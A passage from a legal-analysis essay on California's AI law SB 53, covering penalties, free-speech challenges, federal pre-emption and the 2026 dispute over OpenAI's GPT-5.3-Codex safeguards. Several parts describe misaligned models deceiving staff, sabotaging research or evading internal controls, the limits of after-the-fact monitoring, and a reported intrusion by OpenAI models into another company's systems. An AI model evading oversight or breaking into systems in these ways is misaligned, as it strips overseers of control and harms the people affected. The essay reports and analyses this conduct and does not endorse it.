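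The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. If a developer falsely claims that its model passed a safety test, and no one kept records of how it reached that claim, a developer with the burden loses because it cannot show that the claim was reasonable. If the burden is on the Attorney General, the missing records might prevent the state from proving that the claim was unreasonable. Putting the burden on developers gives them a reason to document the basis for their claims before publishing them.

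### Why an honest mistake does not excuse a broken promise

The good-faith exemption covers only the ban, because it begins "This subdivision does not apply" and that subdivision contains nothing else. The duty to comply with the framework is in subdivision (a), which has no good-faith exemption. The penalty section lists failure to comply with the framework as a separate violation.

Suppose a framework requires "external red-teaming", in which outsiders attack the model to find weaknesses, before any "major release". A company releases an updated model without this testing because it concluded, after careful discussion, that the update was not major. It then announces that it has followed its framework. If a court later decides that the update was a major release, the announcement was false but may be exempt, since the company interpreted an unclear phrase honestly and reasonably. The company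 still broke its duty to comply with the framework, and its careful discussion could at most reduce the penalty.

The Attorney General would therefore often do better to sue a company for violating its framework than for falsely claiming to have followed it. Proving the violation takes evidence of what the framework required and what the company did, but not of what anyone believed.

A framework's requirements may be unclear, as the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 showed. California contract law resolves any remaining ambiguity against the party that caused it, usually the drafter. A framework is not a contract, but the reason for the rule still applies, because the developer alone chose the wording and could have made it clearer. If a court instead accepted any reasonable reading by the developer, it would in effect add the exemption to a duty that the Legislature enacted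 without one.

Developers could also argue that many sentences in their frameworks describe general practice and promise nothing for a particular release, since SB 53 requires a framework that "describes how" the company "approaches" subjects such as testing and security. "We will consult outside experts before each release" is much easier to breach than "We typically consult outside experts", so a company that writes more precisely takes on more legal risk.

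The duty to comply cannot fully replace the ban, because a developer can follow every step of its framework, find a serious danger, and then lie about it. Only the risk clause clearly covers that lie, unless the lie also appears in a document the law requires.

### Smaller developers: a rule without a penalty

The penalty section would be hard to extend to smaller developers because it begins with "A large frontier developer that", and everything after those words depends on them. The official summary at the head of the act describes a civil penalty for noncompliance without mentioning the developer's size, but a summary cannot extend a penalty to companies that the section leaves out.

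The gap was probably deliberate. Smaller developers also face no penalty under the section if they fail to publish a transparency report or report a critical safety incident, so the gap covers all their duties, not just this one. New York has since adopted the same arrangement. The risk clause in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) binds every frontier developer, but the penalties in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) apply only where a large developer is responsible.

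"Smaller" can be misleading here. A finding in the July 2025 draft described companies as spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train models at this scale. A start-up could raise $5 billion, spend two years training its first model and release it in 2027 with no revenue in 2026. SB 53 would set no penalty for anything the company said about catastrophic risk during that launch, although outsiders would know less about its model than about those of established companies. If its revenue reached $600 million in 2028, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for making the same statement in 2029.

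The risk clause still has some effect on such a company. The act protects employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, whatever the frontier developer's revenue. The violation might also support a suit under California's older Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids unlawful business practices.

### One result, four wordings

In a hypothetical example, a large frontier developer tests whether its new model helps novices make a biological weapon. Ten novices each use the model to write a full plan for producing a dangerous pathogen, and experts judge that three of the plans would work. Another ten novices have only the internet, and none of their plans would work.

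The result is worrying but uncertain. If the model made no difference and three of the twenty people would have succeeded anyway, all three would land in the group with the model by chance about 10.5% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before calling a result statistically significant.

Suppose first that the company writes in its system card, "The model gives novices no meaningful help with a biological weapon." This flat denial is the riskiest wording. Three successes against none suggest that the model does help, and under *Matrixx* the company could not dismiss the result as immaterial just because the test was small. The company would probably argue that "meaningful" is a matter of judgement, but a reader would assume that the judgement fits the test results. The exemption is unlikely to help if the writer knew the result. If the writer did not know, the company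 would have to explain why nobody checked. Even if all ten runs had failed, they would be weak support for such a categorical claim, because with a true success rate of 20%, all ten would fail about 11% of the time.

The company's best defence would be that its denial referred to the public version of the model. Developers often test a model with its safeguards switched off to see what it can do at worst. If the public version reliably refused such requests, the denial could be true. The company would still have to show that readers understood the denial that way and that it had tested the safeguards properly.

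The second version gives the result and the method: "With safeguards off, novices using the model succeeded in three of ten runs, against none of ten using only the internet. The test is too small to settle whether the model helps." This is the safest of the versions that contain any information, because every part is true and a reader can see how much the company knows. It could still mislead if the company had left out a second test with seven successes in ten.

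The third version adds two words to the flat denial: "We believe the model gives novices no meaningful help with a biological weapon." Under *Omnicare*, those words do not protect the company if it does not hold the belief. If it does hold the belief, the statement could still be misleading if the undisclosed result conflicts with what readers would assume about the basis for it. If the ten-run test is the only one, the result probably does conflict, because readers would expect the company's tests to support its belief. If five larger studies found no effect and a panel of biologists reviewed all six, the single contrary result is more like the junior lawyer's doubts, and the company could probably state its opinion without mentioning that result, at least under the ban.

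In the last version, the company says nothing about biological weapons. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, guessed that saying nothing, even in interviews and posts, was probably the safest course. That is right for the ban alone, because violating it requires a false or misleading statement.

However, a large developer that leaves the test out of its transparency report could face a penalty of up to $1 million, because the report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the developer conducted under its framework and their results. The good-faith exemption does not apply to that duty. If the system card describes the company's other tests, leaving this one out may also make the card misleading by omission under the ban. The company might reply that the test was an informal experiment outside the framework, which it had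 no duty to report. A smaller frontier developer would not need that argument, because its transparency report does not have to include test results.

### How many violations

Suppose the company puts the flat denial in its system card, a launch post on its blog and a summary for OES. The maximum penalty applies "per violation", so the total depends on how many violations a court counts.

The company would argue that it made one statement and repeated it twice, so the maximum penalty is $1 million. The Attorney General would argue that each publication was a separate act with its own readers, so the maximum is $3 million. The Attorney General's argument is stronger, because the section penalises a developer that "makes a statement", and a company makes a statement each time it decides to publish one.

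The Attorney General could try to add two more violations. The system card is also the transparency report, and the summary for OES is also a required document, so if either misdescribes the test results, it may not be "compliant". That would raise the maximum to $5 million. A court might refuse to penalize the developer twice for the same statement in the same document, which would return the maximum to $3 million.

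Counting one violation per reader would produce far larger penalties. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 violations, mostly individual marketing communications. The maximum under the laws in that case was $2,500 per violation, whereas SB 53's is $1 million, so a blog post with 10,000 readers could in theory bring $10 billion in penalties. A court would be very unlikely to believe that the Legislature intended this, because it had just cut the bill's highest penalty by 90%.

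## From December 2025: whether free-speech law and federal policy allow the ban

A developer facing a penalty could also argue that the ban violates the First Amendment, which limits states' power to restrict speech. SB 53 lets California penalise a company for what it says, and the amendment protects even some false statements.

Courts are most suspicious of laws that single out particular subjects or speakers. The ban singles out both, since it covers statements about catastrophic risk and safety frameworks and applies only to frontier developers. In October 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, considered a state law that protected workers who refused to attend meetings about their employer's political or religious opinions. In *CA Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, Judge Tallman (2026) applied strict scrutiny because the law depended on who was speaking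 and on what subject. Strict scrutiny requires a state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test few laws pass. The court left in place an order blocking the law.

The ban would face a much easier test if the statements it covers are commercial speech.

### Safety claims as commercial speech

In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the US Supreme Court gave commercial speech less protection than other speech, and gave misleading commercial speech none. The Court added in *In re R.M.J.* (1982) that a state may not completely ban information that is only potentially misleading. This limit should have little effect on California's ban, because the ban covers only statements that are actually false or misleading.

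Commercial speech usually means speech that does no more than propose a transaction, as an advertisement does. A system card does not fit that definition, but California's courts use a broader one, which comes from *Kasky v. Nike* (2002).

In the 1990s critics accused Nike of tolerating low pay and dangerous conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued under California's consumer laws, alleging that Nike's defence included false statements. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate about globalisation. The California Supreme Court ruled for Kasky by four votes to three, without deciding whether Nike had lied. It treated speech as commercial when a business, to promote sales, makes factual claims about its own products or operations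 to customers or to people likely to influence them. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it, and the parties settled.

Many safety claims fit the *Kasky* definition. "We tested this model as our framework requires" is a factual claim about the company's own operations, similar to Nike's claims about its factories. Business customers read system cards before they choose a model, and journalists repeat their contents. The compliance clause is therefore easier to defend under free-speech law than the risk clause, which also covers predictions.

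*Kasky* has two weaknesses as a defence of the ban. Federal courts do not have to follow a state court's reading of the First Amendment, and a developer seeking to block the ban would probably sue in federal court. Its definition of commercial speech also leaves out statements that are not meant to promote sales, such as those in an academic paper or a confidential summary for OES.

### Safety claims as opinion or advocacy

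The leading case on false statements that are not commercial speech is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against such lies. The US Supreme Court struck the law down. Six of the nine justices agreed that a statement does not lose all protection just because it is false, though they disagreed about how strictly courts should review such laws. They did not question laws against fraud, perjury or lying to government officials, so California could probably still penalise false summaries sent to OES.

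Justice Stephen Breyer, whose vote was needed for the result in *Alvarez*, noted that most valid laws against lying are limited in some way, for example to lies that harm a particular person. SB 53's ban requires that a falsehood be material, but not that it harm anyone. Breyer also warned against penalties for false statements about history, social science and similar subjects, because people afraid of being found wrong may keep true beliefs to themselves.

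The ban is most vulnerable when a developer is arguing about policy. A chief executive might write in a newspaper that the company's models pose no catastrophic risk and that Congress should not regulate them. The claim about risk falls under the risk clause, but it is also the premise of a political argument. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), a federal appeals court struck down an Ohio law against false statements about political candidates. It did so even though the law punished only knowing or reckless falsehoods, whereas California's ban also covers careless ones.

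The ban may be harder to enforce against conclusions on unsettled scientific questions. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), the maker of a drug for premature babies' lungs sued a competitor over a journal article that reported fewer deaths with the competitor's drug. A federal appeals court rejected the false-advertising claim, holding that conclusions on an unsettled scientific question could not support such a claim when they were drawn from data that nobody had falsified. By analogy, a developer that draws an optimistic conclusion from accurately reported test scores has a good defence, but one that misreports the scores does not. The analogy is imperfect because the article had been peer reviewed and described its methods, while a developer may publish a conclusion without enough detail for anyone to check it.

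A court that accepted these arguments would probably not strike down the whole ban. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a party challenging an entire law on free-speech grounds must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The ban is clearly constitutional when applied to false test results in a sales presentation. A court could protect the newspaper article and leave the ban in force for the presentation.

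### What the good-faith exemption adds

The good-faith exemption makes the ban easier to defend. It protects careful developers who turn out to be wrong, which removes much of the danger that Breyer described. For commercial speech, the exemption protects developers more than the Constitution requires, since a state can stop misleading advertising even if the advertiser made an honest mistake.

The exemption may not be enough for political speech. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official suing for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person may need to prove only carelessness. SB 53's reasonableness requirement resembles the rule for private people. If a court decided that claims about catastrophic risk deserved as much protection as criticism of officials,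 the "intentionally or recklessly" standard that the industry coalition requested would probably have been easier for California to defend.

The developer probably bears the burden of proving the exemption, which could also raise a free-speech problem. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the US Supreme Court held that California could not make taxpayers prove they had not engaged in forbidden advocacy before granting them a tax exemption. The Court reasoned that people who must prove their speech lawful will avoid even lawful speech that comes close to being unlawful. In a case about non-commercial speech, a court might uphold the ban by requiring the Attorney General to disprove the exemption. The state would then lose its advantage when the developer kept no records.

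### Compelled reports and punished falsehoods

A company can comply with the ban by staying silent, but SB 53 also requires it to publish information, and courts use different tests for laws that compel speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the US Supreme Court upheld a rule that lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" must mention that clients who lost might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement reasonably serves a purpose such as preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

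| SB 53 provision | Effect on speech | Main constitutional question |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency report | Compels public statements | Are they commercial facts, or opinions on a contested subject? |
| Incident reports and summaries for OES | Compels statements to the state | Does the state need the information to do its work? |
| Risk clause and compliance clause | Punish false or misleading statements | Is the statement commercial speech? |
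| Duty to comply | Regulates what a developer does | Usually none, though a developer could object to having to write the framework |

The Ninth Circuit has been wary of compelled opinions. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made social media companies report twice a year on their terms of service and how they moderated content, according to Law360's *9th Circuit Reverses Injunction Denial In X Corp's Bid* (2024). The court found that X, formerly Twitter, would probably succeed against some of the reporting requirements, which would have made companies say how they defined contested categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court did not regard those disclosures as commercial speech.

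In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations because the data were factual and relevant to investors. It found that California probably could not require reports on climate-related financial risk, because it thought these forced companies to answer a speculative and contested policy question. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* adds that the court objected to making companies offer predictive and subjective judgements. One of the three judges would have blocked the emissions reports as well. The ruling is preliminary and may face further review.

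A list of tests and scores in SB 53's transparency report resembles emissions data because it consists of facts about the developer's own product. A summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment is more like a climate-risk report, since it may forecast an event that has never happened. California could answer that SB 53 lets each developer choose its methods and thresholds and requires only an account of what it did and found.

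If a court struck down SB 53's reporting requirements, the ban could survive. The act has a severability clause, which tells courts to keep its valid parts if they strike down others. But developers could then avoid the ban by publishing nothing about their tests.

Developers could also use *Sanchez* to challenge the risk clause itself, arguing that if a forecast of climate risk is not commercial speech, a forecast of catastrophic risk from AI may not be either. The state's best reply is that companies usually volunteer safety claims to win customers, whereas they write climate-risk reports because the law requires them to.

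### xAI's suit over training data

The pending case most relevant to the ban concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as the sources of the data and whether the data include copyrighted material. xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak, and was too vague to follow, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

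On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. In the extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the summaries are commercial speech because they help people choose between companies' models. He applied the *Central Hudson* test, which is stricter than *Zauderer*, and found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but not that it was likely to win. He allowed that further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers.

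xAI appealed. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of the company's case at a hearing on 18 November. They had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

AB 2013 compels disclosure and does not ban false statements, so the appeal will not decide whether SB 53's ban is valid. But it could show whether the Ninth Circuit sees a developer's account of its own model as commercial speech. If the court agrees with Bernal, California can argue that test results are at least as useful to customers as a list of datasets. A win for xAI would weaken the legal case for SB 53's reporting duties more than the case for its ban. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California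 in the appeal, pointed out that courts developed the usual definition of commercial speech for voluntary statements, not for legally required reports. Courts could therefore still treat a voluntary claim in a launch post as commercial after a ruling about compelled summaries.

One of xAI's arguments could also help California defend the ban. According to PPC Land, xAI argued in its complaint that its model cards are more useful to consumers than training data because they report how models perform on tests. After making that argument, xAI would struggle to claim that a false statement in a model card has nothing to do with commerce.

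xAI's case suggests that a developer could challenge SB 53's ban before California tries to enforce it. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that xAI could sue because the state would not rule out enforcing AB 2013 against it. The developer would also have to describe statements it wanted to make that California might consider false or misleading, though it would not have to admit that they were false. Few companies would want to publicise such a list.

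### The executive order of December 2025

President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, called for a single, light national standard instead of fifty state standards. It criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name but did not mention SB 53.

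The order told the US Attorney General to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The list had to include any laws that might compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Opponents could apply that description to the reports SB 53 requires, but not to its ban. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules, although the commission's authority over AI developers is doubtful. Another provision concerned state laws that make models alter truthful outputs, which the ban does not do because it regulates what companies say about their models.

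An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would need a legal ground for suing California. The order suggested that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Like the pork law, SB 53 treats companies from California and elsewhere the same. The order also suggested that some state laws conflict with existing federal rules, but no federal statute specifically governs what developers say about catastrophic risk, and state laws against deception have long operated alongside the federal ones the FTC enforces.

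Congress could override SB 53 directly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, congressional leaders left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill. Trump's order asked his advisers to draft new legislation for Congress. As of December 2026, SB 53 remains in force, and no court has blocked its ban.

If Congress overrides state AI laws, how much protection California keeps against false safety claims would depend on the wording of the federal law. The moratorium that the Senate rejected would have exempted many laws that apply to both AI and other products. A similar statute would probably override SB 53's ban, which applies only to AI developers, but still let California sue those developers under its Unfair Competition Law (UCL).

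## February 2026: the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can carry out long computing tasks with little supervision. Fortune (2026) reported that day that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

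The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the High rating obliged OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI had not put them in place. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research. OpenAI rejected the allegation. A spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

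The disputed safeguards concern OpenAI's own use of the model, because a model that is good at hacking might get around the controls meant to contain it inside the company. The allegation was not about OpenAI's separate safeguards against criminals misusing the model.

### The three documents

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, has a table that lists each level of dangerous ability, the risks it creates and the safeguards OpenAI will require. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" are in the risk column, where one of the risks described is that a model that could both work alone for long periods and bypass OpenAI's controls might leave the company unable to track any other danger.

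OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says in its introduction that the company was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". In a note on internal use much later in the card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had always meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

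The Midas Project's position appears in an article it wrote some weeks later, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher).

| | Framework | System card | The Midas Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI needs misalignment safeguards | High cyber ability and large-scale internal use | Only if the model also has long-range autonomy | High cyber ability is enough |
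| Place of long-range autonomy | In the description of a risk | A condition for the safeguards | No condition, and OpenAI cannot measure it reliably |
| Safeguards for internal use | Must meet the "High standard" | Monitoring that OpenAI calls inadequate for this purpose | Below the required standard |

The two sides largely agree about what OpenAI did. It monitored internal use of its coding models, but the system checked the model's actions after they had happened. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report, the internal document that must show its safeguards are sufficient. It argued that the framework did not require such a report in this case.

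### Was the wording ambiguous?

The framework's structure gives some support to OpenAI's reading. The safeguards in the table are "risk-specific", and under the framework, staff are supposed to work out how a harm could happen and then choose safeguards against it. The only risk in the cybersecurity row that involves a misaligned model also requires long-range autonomy. OpenAI could argue that a model that cannot work alone for long cannot cause that harm, so safeguards against it would be pointless.

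The critics can reply that OpenAI put other conditions in the safeguards column. It limited the misuse safeguards to "external deployment" and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, so it could have added a condition about autonomy. Requiring safeguards regardless of autonomy also makes sense as a margin of safety, especially for a company that is unsure how to measure autonomy.

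A second table in the framework lists abilities that OpenAI is still studying. Its entry on long-range autonomy requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High "in any of the Tracked Categories". The table is about how to respond to each ability, so the entry probably applies only to models that have long-range autonomy. If so, it shows OpenAI combining the two conditions, a High rating and long-range autonomy, elsewhere in the same document. If the entry applied to every High model, it would be worse for OpenAI, which was also treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology. On the other hand, if the entry already covers every High model with long-range autonomy, the misalignment line in the cybersecurity row would add almost nothing unless it applied to models without that ability.

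The critics have the better argument about the wording, though OpenAI's reading is not absurd. According to Nolan, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, and reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had looked into the company's explanations and found them unconvincing. None of these critics is neutral. Encode sponsored SB 53, and the Midas Project supported it.

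### Could OpenAI rule out long-range autonomy?

Mowshowitz also argued that OpenAI had a problem even under its own interpretation. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for something like a cyberattack. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability. It relied instead on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer.

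The spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on the proxy tests. The spokesperson said internal experts had confirmed this, including the Safety Advisory Group, the committee of OpenAI staff that oversees the framework. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

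The system card contains evidence for both sides. In simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI took this to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of a set of multi-stage attack scenarios given to it by Irregular, a security company that OpenAI brought in.

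OpenAI's reason for the High rating makes its position harder to defend. It could not rule out that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish, a capability close to the framework's definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI could answer that an automated attack may still be short, or that a model can also reach High just by finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Still, it was cautious in judging the model's cybersecurity capability but not its autonomy, even though its tests for autonomy were weaker.

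Mowshowitz went too far when he wrote that OpenAI had admitted it could not rule out "High" autonomy. OpenAI's framework has no High level for autonomy, and the company wrote only that it had no evidence that the model had this ability and no robust way to test for it.

The two readings of the framework differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. An appendix lists five arguments that OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, and one is that the model cannot act autonomously. So even if the Midas Project is right about the table, OpenAI could have complied by proving that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The appendix suggests doing this with tests of long-range autonomy, but OpenAI had no robust tests of this kind. On OpenAI's reading, it may not need such proof, as long as nobody has shown that the model is autonomous.

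### Breach of the duty to comply

The allegation contains two possible violations of SB 53. The first is that OpenAI failed to follow its own framework.

Good faith would not excuse a breach by OpenAI. Most of the evidence of what the company did is in the system card. OpenAI wrote there that it monitored all internal use of Codex, its coding product, through standard tools, which suggests use on a large scale. It also wrote that its staff had used early versions of the model to debug the model's training.

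OpenAI's main defence would be its reading of the table. It could also argue that it never found that the model had reached High but only treated it that way as a precaution, and that a company should not face a penalty for being more careful than required. A court might sympathise, since developers who expect a penalty for caution will be slower to rate their models as dangerous. But OpenAI had said it was activating the safeguards that go with High, and Altman had told the public without qualification that the model had reached that level.

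A third defence would be that the Preparedness Framework was not the framework SB 53 required OpenAI to publish. OpenAI would then have to identify another document that met the requirement in February. Nolan's report of the company's reply does not include this argument.

### A false statement of compliance

The second possible violation is that OpenAI misdescribed its compliance. Here the state's case is weaker.

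The most obvious candidate for a misleading statement is the phrase "activating the associated safeguards". If the safeguards associated with High included those against misalignment, OpenAI had activated only some of them, and someone who read only the introduction would not know that. Gallagher contrasts the phrase with the acknowledgement on page 29 of the card. OpenAI could reply that the same paragraph of the introduction then describes safeguards for stopping "threat actors", so readers would think of safeguards against misuse. It could add that it disclosed the gap and its reasons in the same document. Its critics built their case from that document, which makes it hard to call the company deceptive.

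OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, raises a similar question. OpenAI says there that the framework requires additional safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, which "include" training the model to refuse malicious requests. That is true but incomplete, and the word "include" indicates that OpenAI is not listing every safeguard.

The spokesperson's confidence in OpenAI's compliance is an opinion about the law. It could mislead if OpenAI had withheld facts that undercut it, such as advice from its lawyers that the framework did require the safeguards. No such advice is publicly known. Without such advice, OpenAI could argue that anyone can check the basis for its opinion in the card.

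OpenAI took a bigger legal risk with its note on the ambiguity, because "our intended meaning" is a claim about what the people who wrote the table meant in early 2025. Their drafts and emails may show whether they meant to require long-range autonomy. If those records showed that they wanted the safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity, the note would be false, and OpenAI could hardly call it reasonable if nobody had asked them. If the records supported the note, OpenAI would have a good answer to the charge of lying but might still have breached the duty to comply, because the public could read only the text.

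By disclosing that its monitoring was weak, OpenAI made the charge of false statement harder to prove but also supplied the best evidence of a breach. Mowshowitz complained that SB 53 was in effect punishing OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not having met them, but he saw no credible argument that OpenAI had complied.

### Who may settle an ambiguity

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group has the final say when it is unclear whether a model is covered. The framework has no similar rule for when the safeguard requirements are unclear. The group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and makes all final decisions, which the board of directors can reverse. These internal arrangements cannot settle how a court will interpret the framework. Otherwise, a company could comply with any promise simply by deciding that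 it had complied.

SB 53 does not stop a developer from explaining its framework in a system card, and doing so helps readers understand how the company interprets its own rules. But the explanation is a problem when the company's compliance depends on it. If OpenAI's note only clarified the framework, the April 2025 text still applied, and the note is the company's argument about what that text meant. If the note materially changed the framework, and the change took effect on release day, OpenAI had 30 days, until 7 March, to publish the new version with a justification. OpenAI promised only to make its meaning more explicit in future versions.

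The timing is a problem for OpenAI on either view. The disputed rule is about internal use, and OpenAI's staff were using the model before its release, so the note probably came after at least some of the conduct it was meant to justify. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before releasing the model. OpenAI had published the framework almost ten months before the release.

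A court could borrow the contract-law rule and read the unclear passage against OpenAI, which drafted it. This would give developers a reason to find and fix unclear passages early. Otherwise, a developer could benefit from vague wording by choosing the most convenient reading after the event.

One objection is that courts use the contract rule only after other ways of finding the meaning have failed, and here they would be using it to impose a penalty. People should be able to know in advance what the law will punish. Another is that OpenAI wrote the table five months before SB 53 became law, when the policy was voluntary and nobody had a legal reason to check the columns against each other. Companies that expect the harshest reading of every promise may also promise less.

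A fairer rule might depend on when the developer published its interpretation. If a company publishes a reasonable interpretation before relying on it, outsiders have a chance to object, and a court could accept that interpretation even if another was slightly better. A company that first offers its interpretation in the document reporting compliance would be held to the one an ordinary informed reader would have chosen. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably lose the argument about the table, although it could still try to show that the model lacked autonomy. It could also easily have avoided the dispute by publishing a corrected table in January.

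Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve disputes like this one before a company releases a model. Even the audits that the Legislature dropped from SB 53 would not have begun until 2030.

### What followed

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Neither Gallagher's article nor Nolan's later reporting mentions a penalty, settlement or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex, so it is unknown whether the office looked into the allegation. The lack of reported action does not show that OpenAI complied, since the office may have lacked the staff for a case, agreed with OpenAI's reading, or decided that the likely penalty was not worth the effort.

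That penalty would have been small. If a court found one breach of the duty and one false statement, the maximum would be $2 million, less than 0.0003% of investors' $730 billion valuation of OpenAI, as reported by Gallagher. Mowshowitz wrote that he would not have delayed the release by a single day to avoid such a fine. He thought the law's main advantage was that "OpenAI appears to have broken the law" is much easier to explain than a dispute about a voluntary policy.

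The question of long-range autonomy came up again in July, after OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. The attack involved later and more capable models, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability in February, but it does mean that OpenAI could no longer so easily rely on its absence. Nolan still listed protection against misalignment during heavy internal use among the framework's responses to a High rating, and did not mention any rewording of the passage.

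By then, OpenAI had published a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (28 May 2026), which it names as its framework under SB 53. The document contains no equivalent of the disputed line. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

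The new document cannot undo a breach in February, but it could affect a later case, in which the Attorney General would first have to show that a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework still binds OpenAI under SB 53. The state could cite OpenAI's statement that the two documents "together describe" its practices. If that argument failed, OpenAI could drop the disputed safeguards without breaching its duty to comply. The compliance clause would then not cover a false claim to have applied them, but the risk clause still would if the claim concerned how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk.

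## 2026: how developers word frameworks and test results under the law

Fear of a penalty under the ban might make developers more precise, naming the test, giving the result and admitting what it cannot show. It might instead make them hedge every claim and stop talking about catastrophic risk except where the law requires it.

When Newsom signed SB 53, commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the ban could push companies to stay silent about risk. One thought the pressure would be strongest when a company's honest view differed from those common in public debate, and compared this to COVID-19. The good-faith exemption does not fully remove this worry, because a court might judge whether a statement was reasonable partly by what most experts believed at the time. Another commenter replied that developers cannot avoid the subject, because SB 53 also makes them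 publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. The first commenter answered that nothing requires them to discuss it in podcasts or blog posts.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It does not require any developer to give interviews, and the public may hear nothing about a powerful model that only the company's staff use. The report has to cover only the assessments that the developer carried out under its framework, so a company that promises fewer assessments in its framework will have less to report later.

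### Promising less

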